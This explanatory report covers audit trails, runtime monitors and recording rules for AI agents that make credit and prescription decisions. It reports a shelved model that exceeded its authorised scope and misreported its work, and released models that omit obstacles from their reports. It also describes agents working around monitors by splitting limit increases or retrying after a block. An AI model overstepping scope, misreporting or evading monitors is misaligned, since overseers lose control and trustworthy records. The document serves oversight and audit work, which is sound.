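# Monitoring AI decisions against approved scope in finance and healthcare: what audit trails can establish

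## How AI decisions are approved, recorded and audited

Banks, brokers, insurers and hospitals use AI systems to make decisions, or to prepare them for a person to make. A regulator or the firm itself must first approve this use and its limits. These limits, the system's *approved scope*, specify which customers or patients the system may deal with, what it may do for them, and on what conditions. To be able to show later that the system stayed within them, the firm keeps an *audit trail*, a set of records from which someone else can reconstruct and judge what happened, who did it and under what authority.

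Long before AI, accountants were testing whether a company's internal rules actually governed its payments, and much of the vocabulary for auditing AI decisions comes from them. With AI, a software update can change how decisions are made, and the system can act on other computer systems without human intervention.

### Two decisions, from approval to action

A hypothetical lender wants to use an AI system to raise credit card limits. The organisation that makes the system is the *provider*, and the lender, which uses it on customers, is the *deployer*. Before launch, the lender's compliance staff write down what the system may do. It may raise the limit of a customer who has held the card for a year and missed no payment in that time. It may never set a limit above $10,000. Any increase of more than $2,000 needs an employee's approval. A risk committee approves the document by signing it,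 and auditors later judge the system's decisions against it.

In November a customer asks for more credit. The AI system handling the request is an *agent*, meaning that it carries out a task in several steps and acts on other systems along the way. It fetches the account history through a *tool call*, a request to another program to read or change something. It then estimates what the customer can afford and chooses a new limit. Another tool call, the one with consequences, requests that the card system raise the limit from $4,000 to $6,500.

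A *runtime monitor* is a program that sits between the agent and the card system and checks events against stated rules as they happen. Some monitors only record events, so the lender learns of a bad increase afterwards. Others can block, change or escalate an action before it takes effect, which is called *enforcement*. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that gives every tool call one of three verdicts: allow, block, or pending, which holds the call until a human reviewer decides. The $2,500 increase is over the threshold, so the monitor holds it. An employee approves it, and the card system changes the limit.

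Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, notes that conventional permission systems judge each request by itself, while an agent may do harm through a sequence of steps that are each permitted. The lender's own rule has this weakness. An agent could raise one customer's limit by $1,900 three times in a week without triggering the approval requirement, unless the monitor adds up the increases. Tallam also proposes responses beyond allow and deny, including narrowing the agent's authority, altering the details of a request and rolling back an effect that has already occurred. The proposal comes from a software vendor and its full design has not been tested on live agents, but the gap it identifies is easy to demonstrate on paper.

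The other decision is a prescription renewal in a clinic. A patient who has taken the same blood pressure tablet for two years is about to run out, and an AI agent handles the renewal, as a pilot in Utah allows. Suppose the approved scope covers drugs on a fixed list that a clinician has already prescribed to this patient, at an unchanged dose, when the patient reports no new symptoms, and all other requests go to a clinician. The agent reads the patient record, asks its questions and sends the renewal to a pharmacy. These steps closely match the lender's, but a mistake is harder to undo. The lender can cut the limit again the next morning, though it cannot take back money already spent. The clinic may not discover a mistake until the patient has taken the tablets, so a monitor that only records decisions is a weaker safeguard there.

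Months later, an *internal auditor* examines both systems. Internal auditors are employees who test the organisation's controls and should be independent of the managers running them. A regulator, such as a banking supervisor or a state health authority, may ask for the same records, some of which the organisation must keep by law.

### One log entry

Most of what the auditor reads comes from a *log*, a time-ordered file of events that a system writes as it runs. An invented entry for the credit card decision might look like this:

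```
time      2026-11-12 14:03:27 UTC
system    limit-agent 3.2, model M-0926
input     account snapshot 88213
action    raise card limit from $4,000 to $6,500
rule      LIM-07 v5: increase over $2,000 needs staff approval
verdict   pending
approver  J. Ortiz, approved 14:21:05 UTC
result    card system set limit to $6,500 at 14:21:09 UTC
```

The time field records the moment of the proposal, in universal time so that entries from different machines can be compared. The system field lists the agent's release and its model separately, because the provider may replace the model while the lender's software stays the same. The input field holds a reference to a stored copy of the account as it stood at 14:03. The live account changes from day to day, so nobody could repeat the decision without that copy. Storing only a reference in the entry also keeps the customer's financial details out of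 a file that many engineers can open.

The action field records what the agent requested, before any evaluation. The rule field includes a version number because the lender may change the threshold in January, and an auditor must judge November's decisions by the rule in force in November. The verdict field records the monitor's assessment of the request. The approver field records which employee released the call and when. Ortiz approved it about eighteen minutes after the proposal but may have spent less time reviewing it. The result comes from the card system and needs its own field because an approved call can still fail or run twice.

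Nian and colleagues distinguish three outcomes when an auditor checks a rule against a record: the action complied, the action violated the rule, or the record is not enough to decide. They prove that if a rule depends on a field, and that field is missing from every entry that could settle the question, the rule is undecidable however many events the system has logged. If the lender's engineers had left out the approver field, an auditor could not tell from the log whether any given large increase had the approval it needed.

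The invented entry also combines the proposal, verdict, approval and result, which a real system would more likely write as separate linked events. Auditors need those links to see how a result was reached. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy blocks an agent from sending an email, so the agent rewrites the message and gets human approval on the second attempt. An auditor who sees only the final email cannot tell whether the first attempt succeeded or a retry worked around the policy. The same would be true of an agent that proposed a limit of $12,000, was refused, and then proposed $9,900.

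A full log is not by itself an audit trail. To judge the Ortiz entry, an auditor also needs the text of LIM-07 version 5, the committee's approval of it, the stored account snapshot, and evidence that Ortiz had the authority to approve. Tallam makes a related distinction between logs labelled as compliance material and evidence designed from the start for auditors, regulators and incident investigators.

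### A well-designed control and one that worked all year

Auditors call a rule such as LIM-07, together with the monitor that applies it, a *control*. They check whether its design could prevent the problem and whether it operated throughout the period under audit. The US accountants' institute, AICPA (2019), defines an audit of internal control over financial reporting as an audit of both design and operating effectiveness. Open Exam Prep's *4.2 Internal Control Design and Operating Effectiveness*, a study guide for auditors, says a control operates effectively when the right person or system applies it as designed, at the right frequency, throughout the period.

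An auditor can judge the design of LIM-07 in an afternoon, without a history of past decisions. She reads the policy, checks that the threshold in the software matches it, and submits an increase of $2,001 in a test environment to see whether the monitor holds it.

Auditors need records from the whole period to establish whether a control operated throughout it. Suppose an update disconnects the monitor on 3 March and engineers restore it on 24 March. The policy does not change, and the auditor's test succeeds in both February and April. Only records from the three weeks of the outage can show that large increases went through with no approver. The study guide calls inquiry alone, such as asking the manager whether the control worked, insufficient. It recommends inspection, observation, analysis of exceptions and *reperformance*, in which the auditor carries out the control again and compares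 results.

To find the gap, the auditor should draw her sample of large increases from the card system and then look for the matching log entries, because a sample from the log cannot include an increase the log missed. If large increases fall evenly over the year, the 21 affected days hold about 5.8% of them. A random sample of 25 then has about a 23% chance of missing the gap, and a sample of 60 has about a 3% chance. With a machine-readable trail, the auditor can compare every increase with its log entry instead of sampling, which is one of the better arguments for paying to keep one.

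Auditors and management also need to judge controls by the same criteria. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing listed companies' controls over financial reporting, directs the auditor to use the same recognised control framework that management uses in its annual evaluation. These standards cover financial reporting, so they apply to a clinic's renewal rule only by analogy. The analogy is close because a renewal rule, like a financial control, can be well designed but switched off for part of the year, such as three weeks in March.

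### Why scope needs watching

Approval and audit records matter because AI agents can't be relied on to stay within their limits. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) relayed the news from the Wall Street Journal, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). One reported reason was a problem with what OpenAI calls scope authorisation. According to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), the model continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to reach external tools or services when that could be unsafe.

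OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards OpenAI adds in production, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases. The test covered only one kind of situation, and Astra's result did not guarantee how the next version would behave. This is the practical reason for deployers to log the model version with every decision and to test again when the version changes.

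Training a model to stay within its authorisation can also make it too passive when it meets resistance. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described this trade-off in remarks relayed by 鲍 in *开发者大会前夜，OpenAI取消原定发布的GPT-6.1 Astra*. A lender may want an agent that never exceeds its authority, while the provider's other customers may complain about one that gives up. The provider has to choose one balance for all of them, so the lender has good reason to put its own monitor between the agent and the card system.

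GPT-6.1 Astra also sometimes failed to report accurately what it had or had not done. OpenAI caught this before release, so it is not evidence of harm at any bank or hospital, but a milder version of the fault remains in released models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the safety document for OpenAI's November models, which OpenAI found were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. An agent's own summary of a task is therefore poor audit evidence. The monitor should write the verdict in the log entry, the card system should supply the result, and the agent should not be able to edit either.

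### Five questions for an auditor

Someone who opens the trail behind the Ortiz entry, or behind the patient's renewal, may want to know any of five things:

1. Is the record genuine and complete? Nobody has altered the entry since the system wrote it, and no limit increase or renewal took place without one.
2. Was the action within scope? The increase met LIM-07, but it also had to meet the other conditions the committee signed, such as a year without a missed payment.
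3. Why did the system take it? The entry gives the new limit and no reason for choosing $6,500 over $5,500.
4. Did a person review it? Ortiz's name and a time are there. Whether Ortiz opened the customer's file is another matter.
5. Was it right? The customer could afford the credit, or the tablet was still the proper treatment for the patient.

These questions are separate because any one of them can have a bad answer while the rest have good ones. For example, a clinic may hold a complete and unaltered record of a prescription renewal that met every rule, had a clear reason and followed a doctor's careful review, and the drug may still harm the patient. The questions also need different evidence, so an auditor who has answered one cannot assume the answers to the others.

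Nian and colleagues give the auditor a different set of questions: what happened, in what context, whether the action complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence can be trusted. They too argue that each condition can fail while the others hold, and they call a system *auditable* when its records are good enough to answer all five questions. Three of the questions concern the record itself, which shows how much work it takes to establish what happened before anyone can judge it. The scheme assesses compliance and responsibility but not the quality of the decision. To judge quality, the lender has to check whether the customer repaid, and the clinic has to check how the patient fared, months after the log entry closed.

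## What financial and health rules require to be recorded

Most financial and health recording rules require a firm to have a system that can log, to keep certain records for a set time, or to preserve the history of changes to a record. Their wording gives little support to the assumption, made by many compliance teams, that if a log meets the legal requirements, the decisions in it do too. The US documents that deal most directly with AI agents impose no recording duty.

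### Automatic logs under the EU AI Act

Most duties in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, apply only to systems the Act classes as *high-risk*. These include systems that assess a person's creditworthiness or price life and health insurance, and AI in medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. Article 12 covers what the system must be able to log, Article 19 covers the logs the provider must keep, and Article 26 covers the logs the deployer must keep.

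The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The system must be able to record events that help identify situations in which it may present a risk or may have changed substantially, help the provider follow the product after sale, and help the deployer monitor its operation. These purposes all concern how the system behaves over time, and Article 12 doesn't require a record from which someone could judge a particular customer's case.

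Article 12 lists minimum fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which includes matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The log must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. No such list applies to credit systems, so a provider could satisfy Article 12 with a log that had no field for the rule version or the approver, as long as the events it captured served the article's three purposes. The biometric list requires the input only where the search found a match, so an auditor looking for people the system wrongly missed would have little to examine.

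Providers must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law says otherwise. *Article 19*, as published by activeMind.legal, limits this duty to logs "under their control". *Record keeping*, a guide to the Act for engineers, gives the same six-month minimum for deployers under Article 26. When a lender rents an AI system that runs on the provider's computers, the provider may hold the model's inputs and outputs while the lender holds the approvals and the final limits. An auditor then needs both sets of records, so the lender would benefit from a contract that gives it access to the provider's logs.

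Six months is a short time for judging a credit decision. If the $6,500 limit from November 2026 had fallen under the Act, the minimum period would have ended in May 2027, before anyone could know whether the customer would repay. Banks will often keep logs longer, because Article 19, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, requires providers that are financial institutions to maintain them with the documentation that financial services law already requires. Article 26 has a matching clause for deployers. The retention period then depends on financial services law, which may have been written for a different kind of document.

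None of these duties applies yet to credit scoring or medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, amended the Act to postpone them, citing delays in technical standards among other reasons. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the postponed uses, and the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date for that group as 2 December 2027. AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, including medical devices, has until 2 August 2028.

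The transition also exempts credit-scoring systems already on the market before December 2027 from the requirements unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards, Orrick notes. A lender could therefore run a system bought in November 2027 for years without an Article 12 log. The lender would need one only if an update counted as a substantial modification, which is one of the things the log is meant to help detect.

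### What the draft logging standards add

Article 12 leaves the details to technical standards, and two are in preparation. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for logging in AI systems. prEN 18229-1 is a European draft that builds on it and ties it to the Act. In June, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the international text had just reached the final draft stage and the European one the enquiry stage, at which national standards bodies comment. The catalogue entry for the European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives a publication date of 30 May 2027. That would leave providers of credit-scoring systems about six months to apply it.

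The European standard will carry legal weight if the EU cites it in its Official Journal. Authorities will then assume that a provider who follows the standard has a product that meets the legal requirements it covers, which is called a *presumption of conformity*. For a logging standard, the presumption would cover the logging requirements but not the loans or treatments the system recommends.

*EU AI Act* (2025), by the German engineering association VDE, summarizes the 2025 draft of the international standard clause by clause. Three things trigger a log entry: routine operation, automated checks of performance or safety, and human intervention. The information to log includes error codes, severity, the operation that failed, retries, fallbacks and escalations, along with time stamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identities. The draft sets no fixed format, though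 an annex offers a sample data structure.

Much of that list helps an engineer diagnose technical faults, such as a failed call to the card system. But if the agent overlooks a missed payment and raises the limit, every component works as built and no error code appears. Unless the lender has chosen to log the payment history the agent relied on, the log entry looks like one for any other successful operation.

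The European draft comes closer to what an auditor checking scope needs. It defines *traceability* under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs a sufficient account of how the system was functioning. The account must let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and that it stayed within its intended purpose. A log built to that definition would provide evidence on the second of the auditor's five questions, whether an action was within scope.

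However, the intended purpose is the provider's description of what the product is for, and the deployer's approved scope is usually narrower. The intended purpose of the lender's system might be "assessing consumers' credit limits". The lender set the $10,000 ceiling and the approval threshold in LIM-07 itself, so the agent could break both while the log showed that it fully conformed to the intended purpose. Only the lender can make sure that the log includes the fields needed to test its own conditions.

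CEN's draft standard defines an event to include an expected change that does not happen, such as an approval that is never given. A system that logs only what occurs would miss this. The draft also uses *integrity* more broadly than most security engineers do, to cover both accuracy and completeness. A claim that logs have integrity "under the standard" would therefore be stronger than the usual claim that nobody has altered them.

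Under the draft, if a hazardous situation could lead to irreversible harm, the provider must ensure that logs are kept until people can identify the harm and trace its source. A medical system would probably need a longer retention period than a credit system whose mistakes a lender can reverse. The draft counts damage to property as harm only when it can lead to injury or interfere with fundamental rights. Discrimination in lending would qualify, but a loan that merely loses the bank money would not, so providers may not have to log some events that matter to the bank's own risk managers.

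### Guidance for banks

In April 2026, US banking agencies replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on *model risk*, the danger of loss from a wrong or misused model. The new guidance, issued as SR 26-2 by the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), covers the development, validation, monitoring and governance of models, including those that banks buy from vendors. It excludes generative and agentic AI because, according to OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

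For the credit card lender, the guidance covers the statistical model that estimates what a customer can afford, but not the agent that calls the model and requests the new limit. It probably also excludes the monitor that holds increases above $2,000, because its definition of a model leaves out deterministic rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it.

The guidance creates no duty, even for the affordability model. The bulletin states that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that a bank will face no supervisory criticism for failing to comply. The agencies also expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank still has to obey lending law, including the duty to give refused borrowers reasons, but this guidance doesn't require it to keep a decision log.

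The guidance is still useful on the fifth question, whether a decision was right. It discusses *outcomes analysis*, in which a bank compares a model's estimates with what later happened. Across 50,000 accounts, such an analysis can show that customers the model rated as safe defaulted twice as often as predicted. It can't settle whether a particular customer should have had $6,500 of credit, because it works on groups. But it uses evidence from after the decision, which none of the logging rules requires.

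The agencies have acknowledged the gap for newer systems. On the same day, OCC (2026) announced that the three agencies planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request collects views and adds no obligations.

Canada chose a broader scope. Guideline E-23, from the federal supervisor OSFI, takes effect on 1 May 2027 and includes AI and machine learning in its definition of a model. It applies to federally regulated banks and insurers, which OSFI expects to keep an inventory of their models and document each one through its life. An auditor could learn from these records which model was in use and what the firm had approved it for, but would still need a log to find out what the model did on a given day.

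### Brokers and the other meaning of "audit trail"

Record-keeping rules for US brokers are older and far more specific. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sets retention periods for dozens of record types. Under the text in FINRA's *SEA Rule 17a-4 and Related Interpretations* (2025), brokers must keep core books, such as the daily record of purchases and sales, for six years and many other records for three. Both kinds must be easily accessible for the first two years. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, examines firms against these rules.

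Since 2023, a broker that stores these records electronically has been able to use a system with "a complete time-stamped audit trail" instead of write-once storage, which nobody can overwrite or erase. The trail must preserve every modification and deletion, the time of each and, where applicable, the identity of whoever made it. It must also allow the firm to recreate the original record. *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), by SEC staff, explains that the SEC added this option so that brokers could use their ordinary business systems.

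An "audit trail" here means the history of a record: who created it, who changed it, and what it contained before. The term can also mean a trail that lets someone reconstruct and judge a decision. Suppose an agent buys a volatile fund for a retired client who asked for low risk, and the broker stores the trade record perfectly. The Rule 17a-4 trail would show that nobody has changed the record since, but it would contain nothing about whether the purchase suited the client. A vendor that advertises a "17a-4 compliant audit trail" may be telling the truth, but a customer may think the trail also shows whether decisions were appropriate.

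The duty also covers only final records. WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) notes that a broker-dealer need not keep drafts and iterations unless another provision requires it. The law firm's example is the daily trading record, which changes with every purchase and sale. The rule protects the day's record but not each intermediate state. This is sensible for human bookkeeping, but an agent's intermediate states may include a refused first attempt, which an auditor needs to spot a workaround. The audit-trail option does not itself require the broker-dealer to keep that attempt.

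Another clause requires the storage system to verify automatically that its processes for storing and retaining records are complete and accurate. This helps with the first question, whether the record is genuine and complete, but it covers only records that reach the system. If an agent placed a trade through an unmonitored connection, no record of it would reach the system, and the check would still pass.

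Some less prominent parts of Rule 17a-4 are more useful for judging scope. A broker must keep every version of its compliance and supervisory manuals until three years after it stops using them. An auditor can then look up the limits that applied to an agent on the day of a trade, provided the firm wrote them into the manual and not only into its software. The broker must also keep, for three years, evidence that a customer gave someone discretionary authority over an account. An auditor needs that evidence to tell whether an agent that traded without asking had the authority to do so.

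Brokers must keep their reports on unusual account activity for 18 months or be able to produce them promptly on request. If the computer system has changed so much that it can no longer reproduce a report in any format, the firm must provide a record of the parameters that generated it. This provision covers only these reports, but the same approach would also suit AI decisions. A firm that replaces a model should keep enough information about the old one to explain its output.

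An outside company that prepares or maintains a broker's required records must also file a written undertaking to let regulators examine them. SEC staff describe a less demanding undertaking for cloud services, available only if the broker can access its records without the vendor's help. A broker that needs the vendor to decrypt the records would not qualify. These requirements are firmer than the AI Act's, which places the duty to keep logs on whoever controls them.

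### FINRA on agents that exceed their authority

Rule 17a-4 does not mention prompts, tool calls or model versions, but FINRA has begun to discuss them in its annual oversight reports. In the 2026 report, FINRA (2025) warned that agents may act "beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority" and that their multi-step reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider how to track an agent's actions and decisions, where to place human review, and how to restrict what an agent can do. For generative AI in general, it mentioned storing logs of prompts and outputs and recording which model version was in use and when.

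These suggestions fit the five questions better than any binding rule does. A record of model versions helps establish that an agent was the one the firm had approved. Prompt and output logs show what the system received and produced, which is partial evidence of why it acted. But the report states that it creates no new legal or regulatory requirements, and a firm would not breach a rule just by ignoring these suggestions. FINRA's existing rules still apply to AI, including the duty to maintain a reasonable system of supervision. An examiner could ask a firm to explain how it supervises an agent whose actions it doesn't record.

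FINRA published its next report on 7 December 2026. In *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, Almazora (2026) wrote that a quarter of member firms had reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. The figure counts firms, not decisions, so it can't show how much work agents do. FINRA again named drift beyond intended scope as a risk and added that agents can compound hallucinated errors by basing later steps on an invented fact.

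The practices it suggested include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and narrow access that excludes systems for trading, payments or account changes. The credit-limit agent could not meet the access restriction, because its job is to change accounts. A broker that follows the restriction depends less on a perfect log, because an agent without access to the trading system cannot place an unauthorised trade. For brokers that do connect AI to a market, the SEC's Market Access Rule separately requires risk controls on orders.

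### Records in clinics and medical products

US health rules also predate AI agents. The Security Rule under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, applies to most clinics, hospitals and health insurers and to the companies that handle data for them. Its *audit controls* standard requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in information systems containing or using electronic patient data. The standard does not specify which fields to record. The rule requires organisations to keep their security documentation for six years but sets no explicit retention period for activity logs.

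When the renewal agent opens the blood pressure patient's chart, an audit control should record the access. An auditor could use that record to find an agent that read the charts of patients who hadn't requested anything. The record wouldn't show whether renewing the tablets was sensible, because the standard covers use of the data system rather than quality of care.

Access logs can still help show whether a doctor reviewed a decision carefully, though the drafters of the logging rules did not have that use in mind. If a doctor approved a renewal and the log shows that the doctor never opened the chart, that is evidence against a careful review. A log showing that the doctor opened the chart is weaker evidence for one, since the doctor may not have read it. If the clinic lets the agent work under the doctor's login, the log attributes the agent's reading to the doctor and cannot show whether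 the doctor opened the chart.

Drug and device companies must follow Part 11 of Title 21 of the US federal regulations, which covers electronic records required by other Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules, such as drug manufacturing records. It generally doesn't cover an ordinary clinic's patient charts. Part 11 requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails of the entries and actions that create, modify or delete records. Changes must not hide earlier content, and companies must keep the trail as long as the record. The FDA has said since 2003 that it will use discretion in enforcing some Part 11 provisions, including the audit trail requirement.

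Part 11 closely resembles the SEC's audit-trail option and has the same limit. If an AI system at a drug factory releases a contaminated batch, the trail can prove that the release record is original, but detecting the contamination requires laboratory testing. Part 11 is stricter about human review than most of the other rules, because an electronic signature must include the signer's name, the time and the meaning of the signature, such as review or approval. In the lender's log, a reader has to infer that meaning from the "approver" field. A stated meaning shows what the signer took responsibility for, although it can't show how much care they took.

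The FDA has also begun to consider how AI devices work for patients, beyond what records show. In September 2025 it requested public comment on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices in real use, where patients and clinical practice may differ from those in pre-approval tests. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Both documents bear on the fifth question, which most recording rules do not address, but neither requires manufacturers to record anything. Separate FDA procedures set requirements for a device's intended use and for changes planned in advance.

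Manufacturers of these devices already have to investigate complaints and report deaths and serious injuries in which a device may have played a part. The industry considers existing controls sufficient, and a second system of records would cost money without necessarily finding more problems. But complaints and injury reports depend on someone noticing a harm and connecting it to the device. A patient whose blood pressure stays slightly too high for a year because an agent kept renewing an inadequate dose may never complain. To find that patient, a manufacturer or clinic would have to track outcomes routinely, including those of people who report nothing.

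### Does a compliant log show a compliant decision?

Suppose a customer missed a payment in June, which disqualifies them from a limit increase under the lender's own rules, and the agent raises their limit by $1,500 in November anyway. The system logs the increase automatically, the lender keeps the log for six months, and the storage preserves every change. The log could satisfy Article 12 and the storage could meet the technical standard of Rule 17a-4, if either applied, even though the increase broke the conditions that the risk committee had signed. A lender can also make a proper decision and then lose the record of it.

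The European draft's definition of traceability provides the best argument for the common claim, because it connects logs to the limits of a system's use. But the definition requires only that logs allow someone to verify conformity. Someone still has to check them, and if that person finds a violation, the logs have still worked as the draft intends.

An auditor can often conclude more from a missing record than from a complete one. If a rule requires an approval and the firm can't produce a record of it, she has good reason to treat the control as failed. If the record exists, she still has to check whether the approver had authority and whether the conditions were met. Firms that want their logs to support a stronger conclusion have to record information that the law mostly leaves optional: the version of the internal rule, the value of each condition at the time, and any refused attempts.

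The table shows the rules as of December 2026. The last column lists, by number, which of the auditor's five questions each record can provide some evidence for: (1) whether the record is genuine and complete, (2) scope, (3) reasons, (4) human review and (5) correctness. That evidence may not be enough to settle the question.

| Rule or document | Who records what | How long | Status | Questions |
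|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Providers build in event logging; providers and deployers keep the logs they control | At least six months | Applies from 2 December 2027 (credit scoring) and 2 August 2028 (medical devices) | 1, 2 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1 | Providers log operation, errors and human intervention | Depends on law and type of harm | Final draft and enquiry draft at last report | 1, 2, some of 4 |
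| US model risk guidance (SR 26-2) | Banks document and test models; generative and agentic AI excluded | No set period | In effect, not enforceable | 5, for groups of decisions |
| OSFI Guideline E-23 | Canadian banks and insurers keep a model inventory and documentation | Through the model's life | Takes effect 1 May 2027 | 2 |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Brokers keep business records, with their change history or in write-once storage | Three or six years for most records | Binding | 1, some of 2 |
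| FINRA oversight reports | Brokers consider logging agent actions, prompts, outputs and model versions | No set period | Suggestions only | 1, 2, some of 3 and 4 |
| HIPAA audit controls | Clinics, hospitals and health insurers record activity in patient data systems | No explicit period for logs | Binding | 1, some of 4 |
| 21 CFR Part 11 | Drug and device companies record changes to required records, and signatures | As long as the record itself | Binding, with enforcement discretion | 1, 4 |
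| FDA request (2025) and discussion paper (2026) | No recording duty | None | Consultation | 5, if rules follow |

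## Approved scope and how much of it a machine can check

Before an auditor can use any of these records to judge an action, she needs an exact statement of what the approval permitted. *Approved scope* is a set of permitted pairs of situation and action, with conditions attached to each pair and a set of system versions that may act. Suppose that version *v* of a system takes action *a* in situation *s* at time *t*. The action is within scope if all three of these hold:

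- The pair (*s*, *a*) is in *P*(*t*), the set of permitted pairs in force at time *t*.
- Every condition attached to that pair is true at time *t*.
- Version *v* is in *V*(*t*), the set of approved versions at time *t*.

A list of actions is not enough to define approved scope, because the same action can be proper in one situation and improper in another. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, a report from the UK regulator of medicines and devices, gives an example. Participants regarded a recommendation to walk 10,000 steps a day as ordinary lifestyle advice, but thought it could be medical advice if the person was taking obesity medication.

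Approved scope is usually narrower than *access permission*, which is what the system's credentials let it do. The credit card lender's agent needs write access to the card system, and that access may let it set any limit up to $25,000 or cut a limit to zero. The lender should narrow this access, for instance by making the card system reject any limit above $10,000 from this agent, because a hard ceiling works even when the monitor is down. But the lender can't make the access match the scope exactly, because some of the scope's conditions depend on facts that the card system doesn't store.

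Scope also differs from *purpose*, which is what the approval was meant to achieve. The lender's risk committee wanted reliable customers to get somewhat more credit without waiting for an employee. An auditor can't infer that aim from the permitted pairs, and the committee may never have written it down.

### Written scope in medicine

US device approvals distinguish a product's *intended use*, its general function, from its *indications for use*, the conditions it treats and the patients it is for. UpDoc is a phone app for people who take insulin. Its maker describes it as the first cleared platform with language models that patients talk to directly, according to HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026). The app's indications are short and fairly exact. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* limits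 it to adults diagnosed with type 2 diabetes, by prescription only, and rules out patients with type 1.

A program can check age from a date of birth. The two diabetes clauses need different evidence. The indication requires a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes, which the patient's record shows, while the exclusion applies to anyone who has type 1, whether or not the record shows it. Adults whose type 1 diabetes develops slowly are often diagnosed with type 2 at first. Such a patient meets the indication but also falls under the exclusion, and a program that reads only the diagnosis code would miss the exclusion.

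The approval also leaves part of the scope to a clinician. The app bases its instructions on a treatment plan in which the clinician sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, and the method of adjusting them. To judge whether one dose was within scope, an auditor needs the clearance, the patient's plan as it stood that day, and the app's version.

Many approvals are vaguer. Zapotoczny and colleagues examined 952 US marketing submissions for AI devices and found no age indicator in 565 of them (59.3%), according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Nobody can build an age test from an approval that doesn't mention age. Yet a device's performance can depend on the patient's age. The American College of Radiology describes a scenario based on a real device for adults that performed poorly in children under two.

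An approval of this kind covers a device at one point in time. *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that US regulation is designed for devices that stay largely unchanged, but AI products change more than that. A *predetermined change control plan* lets a maker get specified later changes approved in advance. The plan describes the changes, the tests each one must pass, and the risks. FDA reviews it with the device, and the maker can then make those changes without applying again.

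FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the maker can verify. All of them must keep the device within its intended use. If the maker makes a significant change that is not in the plan, or skips the tests for a planned one, it will probably need a new application. Under the definition above, the plan specifies *V*(*t*) by a rule instead of a list. A version is approved if the maker reached it from the cleared version through planned changes that passed their tests.

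A program can check some requirements in UpDoc's plan, such as that imported glucose readings match manually entered ones exactly and that updated software passes every automated test. The plan also forbids changes to "core clinical decision-making" but lets the maker add dose calculations for meals, and only clinicians can say whether a new mealtime calculation makes such a change. The maker may also update the highest dose that a clinician can configure, so an auditor can't assume that the maximum in the original clearance still applies. FDA's public summary mentions six categories of change but lists five, so an outsider can't tell whether an unfamiliar change belongs to the missing category.

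### Written scope in finance

Finance has no single equivalent. A bank's *model inventory*, its register of the models it uses, usually lists an approved use for each, such as "credit limits for existing cardholders". Such an entry is closer to a purpose than to a set of permitted pairs.

*Delegated lending authority* is more exact. A bank's board lets certain staff approve credit up to set limits, which often vary by product and by the borrower's risk grade. The limits commonly apply to everything a borrower owes the bank, so that an officer can't get around them by splitting a large loan into smaller ones. A bank that lets an agent lend has to decide where the agent fits in this hierarchy of limits.

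An *investment mandate* is a client's written instruction to a portfolio manager, for example to buy no tobacco shares and to keep no more than 10% of the money in any one company. If a company's shares double in price, the portfolio can go over 10% without a trade, and a monitor that checks only trades would miss the breach. No action was out of scope, though the mandate may give the manager a deadline for selling.

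### A card-limit mandate as six tests

Suppose the lender's risk committee replaces its short policy with a fuller mandate. Under the new mandate, version 3.2 of the agent, running model M-0926, may raise a card limit by up to $2,000 without an employee's approval if the account meets six conditions.

| Condition | Test | What a machine can settle |
|---|---|---|
| The customer has held the card for 12 months | Opening date is at least 12 months before the decision | Decidable from recorded fields |
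| The customer has missed no payment in the last 12 months | No due date in that period with less than the minimum paid | Decidable from recorded fields, once the lender defines "missed" |
| The new limit is no more than $10,000 | Proposed limit ≤ $10,000 | Decidable from recorded fields |
| The customer's income is verified | "Income verified" flag set within the last 12 months | Checkable through a proxy |
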